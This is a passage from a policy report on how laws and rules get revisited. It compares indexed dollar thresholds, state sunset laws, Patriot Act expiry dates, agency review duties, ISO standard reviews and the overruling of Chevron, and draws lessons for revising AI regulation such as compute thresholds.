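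The three-year limit makes the House draft less risky than a permanent bar, since states would get their authority back unless Congress renewed the bar. But by then companies would have built their systems around the federal definition, and a state that wanted a different definition would have to ask them to change those systems.

### Whether a law is easiest to change before anyone complies

Both rewrites fit the idea that a law is easiest to change before people have spent money complying with it. Companies in Colorado had not yet begun yearly assessments, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties just before they started. Each law's duties were set to begin long after it passed, which gave opponents time to organize and legislators time to reconsider. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, so there was little time to revise it first.

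Money that companies have already spent on compliance doesn't always make a law harder to change. EU legislators weakened the duty to train staff 17 months after it took effect, when some companies had presumably already paid for courses. A company that met the stricter version also met the looser one, so the change cost it nothing more. Tightening a rule does make companies spend more, so the direction of a change may matter as much as its timing. Companies that have already paid may even defend a law against delay, since a delay lets their competitors avoid the same expense.

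Changing a law early has a serious disadvantage, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because nobody has seen the law work yet. Companies can estimate what compliance will cost them, but people often don't know that the law would protect them, and nobody can count the harms it would have prevented. Early revision is likely to favour whoever has the best forecasts and the most lawyers. The EU's new bans, which address harm that was already visible, are an exception.

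An early rewrite does not mean that anyone has examined the whole text. Negotiators concentrate on the disputed clauses, which in Colorado were the expensive duties. The new act kept all 14 items on the old act's list of technologies such as calculators and spell-checkers, but dropped the condition that had made the list harmless.

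## Devices that force a rule to be reviewed, and their record

Automatic adjustment is one of several devices meant to stop a rule from lasting only because nobody looks at it again. Companies planning a merger must notify the US government if the deal is worth more than a set amount. Congress told officials to adjust that amount every year, and it has risen from $50 million in 2001 to $133.9 million in 2026. US banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but no law adjusts that threshold, and it has been the same since 1972.

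### Two dollar thresholds

The Treasury set the cash threshold by regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) The adjustment is simple to calculate:

indexed threshold = original threshold × (price index now ÷ price index then)

The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index* puts the index at 41.8 for 1972, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts it at 337.5 for October 2026. The $10,000 threshold, indexed to consumer prices from 1972, would be about $80,700 ($10,000 × 337.5 ÷ 41.8).

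| | Cash reports | Merger notices |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | $10,000 (1972) | $15 million (1976) |
| Raised by Congress | Never | To $50 million, from February 2001 |
| Automatic adjustment | None | Every year since 2005 |
| Threshold in 2026 | $10,000 | $133.9 million |
| If tied to consumer prices | About $80,700 | About $95 million, starting from $50 million in 2001 |

A reporting threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter as prices rise. Today, $10,000 buys roughly what $1,240 bought in 1972, so banks now report many transactions that the original rule would have ignored. They filed about 167 million reports in the ten years to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5 percent of them through the main federal portal, and that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014. An unopened report may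 still deter a criminal or help a later investigation, but that benefit is uncertain and the paperwork is substantial.

The Treasury could raise the threshold without waiting for Congress. Its financial crimes bureau agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports, but GAO still lists it as open. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

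Congress has also been considering a House bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A committee approved the bill 30 to 24 (ABA Banking Journal (2026)) and sent it to the full House in March (U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1799* (2026)). A Senate bill uses the same figure (McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025)), and two House members proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*). A $30,000 threshold would still be well under half the inflation-indexed figure.

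The merger threshold was once just as neglected. Congress raised it in 2001 for the first time in nearly 25 years (Wrobel 2001, *Groundbreaking Legislation Changes Thresholds and Filing Fees for Premerger Notification*). During that time, the law required the Federal Trade Commission to report to Congress every year on how the system was working and to recommend any changes. Congress received more than twenty of these reports before it acted. The original threshold of $15 million, set in 1976, was equivalent to about $47 million by 2001, so the increase to $50 million did little more than make up for inflation.

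In the year the higher threshold took effect, the number of reported deals fell by 52 percent, from 4,926 to 2,376. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2002) attribute most of this drop to the change in the law. But the total value of reported deals also fell, from about $3 trillion to $1 trillion. Small deals add little to that total, so the merger boom must have been ending as well.

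The same law introduced the yearly adjustment. The first adjustment raised the threshold to $53.1 million in March 2005, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2005). Each January the commission now publishes the new figures in a short notice, such as its *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), so the threshold changes without anyone having to win a vote or reopen the argument over merger law.

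The choice of index can also go unexamined. Congress tied the merger threshold to gross national product, which rises with economic growth as well as with prices. The threshold is therefore about 40 percent higher than it would be if Congress had tied it to consumer prices. The choice would matter far more for the 10^26 compute threshold, because it would determine whether the threshold rose or fell.

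### State sunset laws

A *sunset clause* ends a rule or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a campaign group for open government, came up with the idea of applying sunset clauses to a whole set of state agencies, and a Denver lawyer named Craig Barnes coined the term "sunset" (*Sunset Laws*).

Colorado's 1976 law limited each board and commission in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies to six years, with a third of them up for termination every other year, according to the Nevada Legislature. Before a vote, each chamber had to hold a public hearing at which the agency had to prove that the public still needed it. Legislators also had to consider nine factors, including how effective the agency was and how far it had involved the public in its decisions.

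Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reports that another 35 states had adopted sunset laws by that year. By then, legislatures had terminated 271 boards and agencies, or seven to eight per state over six years, and reorganized many others. That count doesn't measure how much the public gained, since closing a dormant board saves little.

Florida's deregulation of trucking in 1980 was more substantial. Since 1929, the state had controlled which trucking firms could operate and what they could charge. Those powers expired after an unusually thorough review, although the Florida Trucking Association lobbied hard to keep them. Normally, the association would only have had to block a repeal bill, but under the sunset law it needed a majority for renewal and couldn't get one.

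Alabama's legislature scheduled so many agencies for termination votes that it could seriously evaluate only a few of them. If legislators have no time to examine an agency, a vote to renew it is not evidence that it works, but the agency's supporters can still say that the legislature recently approved it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* calls the states' experience with sunset laws mixed and notes that some states repealed theirs. According to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, in 1992 one state stopped having its agencies expire automatically every six years, so an agency's critics must once again get the legislature to pass a bill to close it.

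Research on the wider effects is also mixed, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. A newer study by Ryan Quandt compares states from 1963 to 2022 and separates sunset clauses for agencies, sunset clauses for individual rules, and reviews led by the governor. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, reports meaningful economic gains that depend heavily on the design. Comparing states before and after they adopt a law is a reasonable method, but a state that adopts a sunset law may be deregulating in other ways at the same time. Faster growth also wouldn't show that legislators had ended the right rules.

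Sunset votes also give legislators something to bargain with. The Mercatus Center describes sunset review as a way for a legislature to influence an agency by making its threats against the agency credible. Legislators can also use the threat of letting an agency expire against one another. In 2017 five Texas licensing boards, including the one for doctors, were about to expire. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, used the bill extending them as leverage for an unrelated bill about which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the boards. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor used his disaster powers to keep it open.

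### Surveillance powers with an expiry date

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many members had doubts about the new surveillance powers but didn't want to delay them, so Congress added a sunset clause under which 16 sections would expire at the end of 2005. That would give it four years to learn how investigators used them.

After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and access to business records, and for a third power from 2004. Congress had extended all three several times by 2011.

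From 2006, a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use the business-records section to collect most Americans' phone records. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, while the programme was still secret. The debate changed only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about the programme. The section next expired in June 2015, and within two days Congress passed a law ending bulk collection. Congress let all three powers lapse in March 2020.

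The expiry date gave critics of the programme a vote that congressional leaders could not postpone for long. But the earlier renewals show that a deadline doesn't give legislators the information they need, which in this case came from a leak. For an AI rule, that information would have to come from disclosure duties like those in SB 53.

Renewal can also expand a power. Section 702, which Congress created in 2008 and renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government also collects Americans' messages with the foreigners it is watching. In April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant to search for those messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The law that passed widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. Both sides have had to repeat much the same campaign every few years, which is easier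 for an intelligence agency with permanent staff than for a small civil liberties group.

### Review duties for federal agencies

A *review duty* requires someone to reassess a rule, but the rule stays in force in the meantime. Under Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, US agencies must review certain regulations within ten years of publishing them. The agency considers whether the rule is still needed, what complaints have been made about it, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how far technology and the economy have changed. The agency then decides whether to keep, amend or rescind it.

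The list of factors would suit AI regulation well, though the ten-year interval would not. The duty also covers only rules with a "significant economic impact" on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organizations. The act doesn't define that phrase precisely, so agencies have wide discretion over which of their rules qualify. The review is also meant to find ways to reduce the burden on small organizations, so an agency that followed this purpose closely would rarely ask whether a rule had become too weak.

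An earlier GAO report, *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law mostly left the rule unchanged, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. This may partly reflect selection, because an agency that volunteers to review a rule usually suspects a problem. Staff who must review a rule on a set date may not suspect a problem and may have more urgent work.

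In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services tried to strengthen the duty by issuing a regulation under which most of its other regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them on time. Santa Clara County and several health groups sued, fearing that important protections would lapse because officials had missed a deadline. The Biden administration delayed the regulation and withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken far more work than the department had estimated.

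An expiry date would have made the reviews hard to ignore, but good rules could have lapsed by accident. An agency that misses a Section 610 review risks much less. Since 1996 small businesses have been able to go to court over a missed review, but the court can only order the agency to carry it out, and the agency may then decide to change nothing.

### The five-yearly review of ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its voluntary international standards at least every five years. The national standards bodies that take part in the relevant committee have about 20 weeks to vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. They also report whether their country uses it. The committee normally follows the majority, and a standard that fewer than five countries use is a candidate for withdrawal.

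Asking whether a standard is used helps identify standards that no longer serve a purpose. It is less helpful when a flawed standard has been widely adopted, since wide use counts in favour of keeping it. The companies that adopted it also supply many of the experts on the committees and have already paid to comply with the current version.

ISO members reviewed the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the organization's best-known standard for quality management, and voted in 2021 to leave it unchanged. That confirmation did not prevent the committee from deciding two years later to revise the standard, without waiting for the next five-yearly review. When ISO published the 2015 edition, certified companies had three years to move to it from the previous one, which spread out the cost of switching.

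ISO and its partner body for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. Its first regular review is due by the end of 2028. Five years is a reasonable interval for a slow-changing subject such as screw threads, but it is too long for AI, because a committee that waited for the deadline would be reviewing a text written before the first models that could work for hours as agents.

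### How Chevron rose and fell

Courts have no timetable for reviewing their precedents. To get the US Supreme Court to overrule one, someone has to bring a suitable case, pay for years of litigation and persuade four of the nine justices to hear it. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) stood for forty years before the Court overruled it.

The case concerned air pollution permits. In areas with dirty air, a company needed a strict permit to build or modify a major "stationary source" of pollution. Under Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole factory as one source, as though it sat under a bubble. A company could install a new boiler without that permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow this.

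Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a unanimous court of six, as three justices did not take part. He upheld the agency's reading under a two-step test. A court should first ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise issue. If it had not, the court should ask only whether the agency's interpretation was reasonable, even if the judges would have preferred another.

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill studied how the justices decided *Chevron* and called it an "accidental landmark." He found no sign in their papers that they meant to change the law, and Stevens thought he was restating it. The Supreme Court often ignored the two questions in the next few years. But the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulations, began to use them as a general test. Government lawyers promoted the test because it helped them win, and Antonin Scalia became its leading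 defender after he moved from that court to the Supreme Court in 1986.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77 percent of the time when judges applied the *Chevron* test and about 39 percent when judges decided the question for themselves. Some of the gap may exist because judges were more willing to apply the test when they already thought the agency was right.

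In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, with three justices dissenting.

Chief Justice John Roberts concentrated on three of the factors the Court weighs before it overrules a precedent.

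1. **Quality of reasoning.** The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to decide questions of law when they review an agency's action. Roberts wrote that neither *Chevron* nor any later decision had tried to reconcile the test with that act.
2. **Workability.** The test depended on whether a statute was ambiguous, and after forty years judges still disagreed about how much doubt counted as ambiguity.
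3. **Reliance.** People may have arranged their affairs around a precedent. Roberts thought they could not reasonably have relied on *Chevron*, because the Court had kept adding exceptions and agencies could change their interpretations.

In other cases the Court has also considered whether a precedent fits with related decisions and whether the facts or the law have changed since it was decided. None of these factors has a fixed weight, so justices can apply the same ones and reach different results.

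Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress had drafted many laws with *Chevron* in mind and could have abolished the test at any time. She took forty years without a repeal as a sign that Congress accepted it. But a repeal needs agreement between both chambers and usually the president, so a rule can survive even if many legislators dislike it. Roberts thought the Court had made a mistake and should fix it itself.

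*Chevron* fits this report's definition of an unexamined decision quite well with respect to the 1946 act. The justices had argued at length about air pollution, but they had not considered whether a general test of deference was compatible with the act, which was already 38 years old. Any judge who later applied the test could have raised the question.

Roberts left the results of earlier cases in place to limit the disruption from the change. Someone challenging a regulation that the Court had upheld under *Chevron* would need to show more than that the old decision had relied on *Chevron*.

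*Loper Bright* may nevertheless make other early choices harder to revise. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt a new reading of an ambiguous statute when technology or administrations changed. Now a court decides the best reading, which binds the agency until the court reverses itself or Congress amends the law. At oral argument, Justice Kagan used AI as her example of a subject where Congress can't see far ahead and would want experts to fill the gaps. Congress can still give an agency that power, but it has to remember to write it into the statute.

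### What happens if nobody acts

| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts | Can the reviewer change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly adjustment of the merger threshold | The Federal Trade Commission | The old figure stays, but the commission breaks the law | Only by applying the formula |
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The rule or agency ends | Yes |
| Section 610 review | The agency that issued the rule | The rule stays | Yes |
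| Yearly report on mergers | The Federal Trade Commission | The rule stays | No, it can only recommend changes |
| ISO review | National standards bodies and the committee | The standard stays until the committee decides | Yes |
| Overruling a precedent | A party to a lawsuit, then the court | The precedent stays | Yes, if the court has authority over it |

The merger threshold improved when Congress replaced a duty to report with a duty to adjust. California's yearly reassessment of SB 53's definitions is a duty to report, so it has the same weakness as the two decades of merger reports. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to change the Act's compute threshold itself, but the Treasury had the same kind of power over the threshold for cash reports for half a century and did not use it. An amendment clause in a company's safety policy also allows the people who review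 the policy to change it, although they may use that power to weaken their own obligations.

The default also determines who has to lobby. Under a sunset clause, a rule's supporters must win again at every renewal. That worked well in Florida, where the rule protected established trucking firms from competition. A law against catastrophic AI risks instead spreads its benefits across the public and imposes its costs on a few well-funded companies. If such a law expired automatically, those companies could end it just by delaying the renewal vote.

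A legislature could set an expiry date for a doubtful number and leave the rest of the law in force. For example, a statute could keep the compute threshold at 10^26 for two years and then lower it to 10^25 unless an agency published its reasons for choosing another figure. Companies that objected to the lower threshold would have a reason to produce evidence before the deadline, and the law would stay in force even if no one acted in time.
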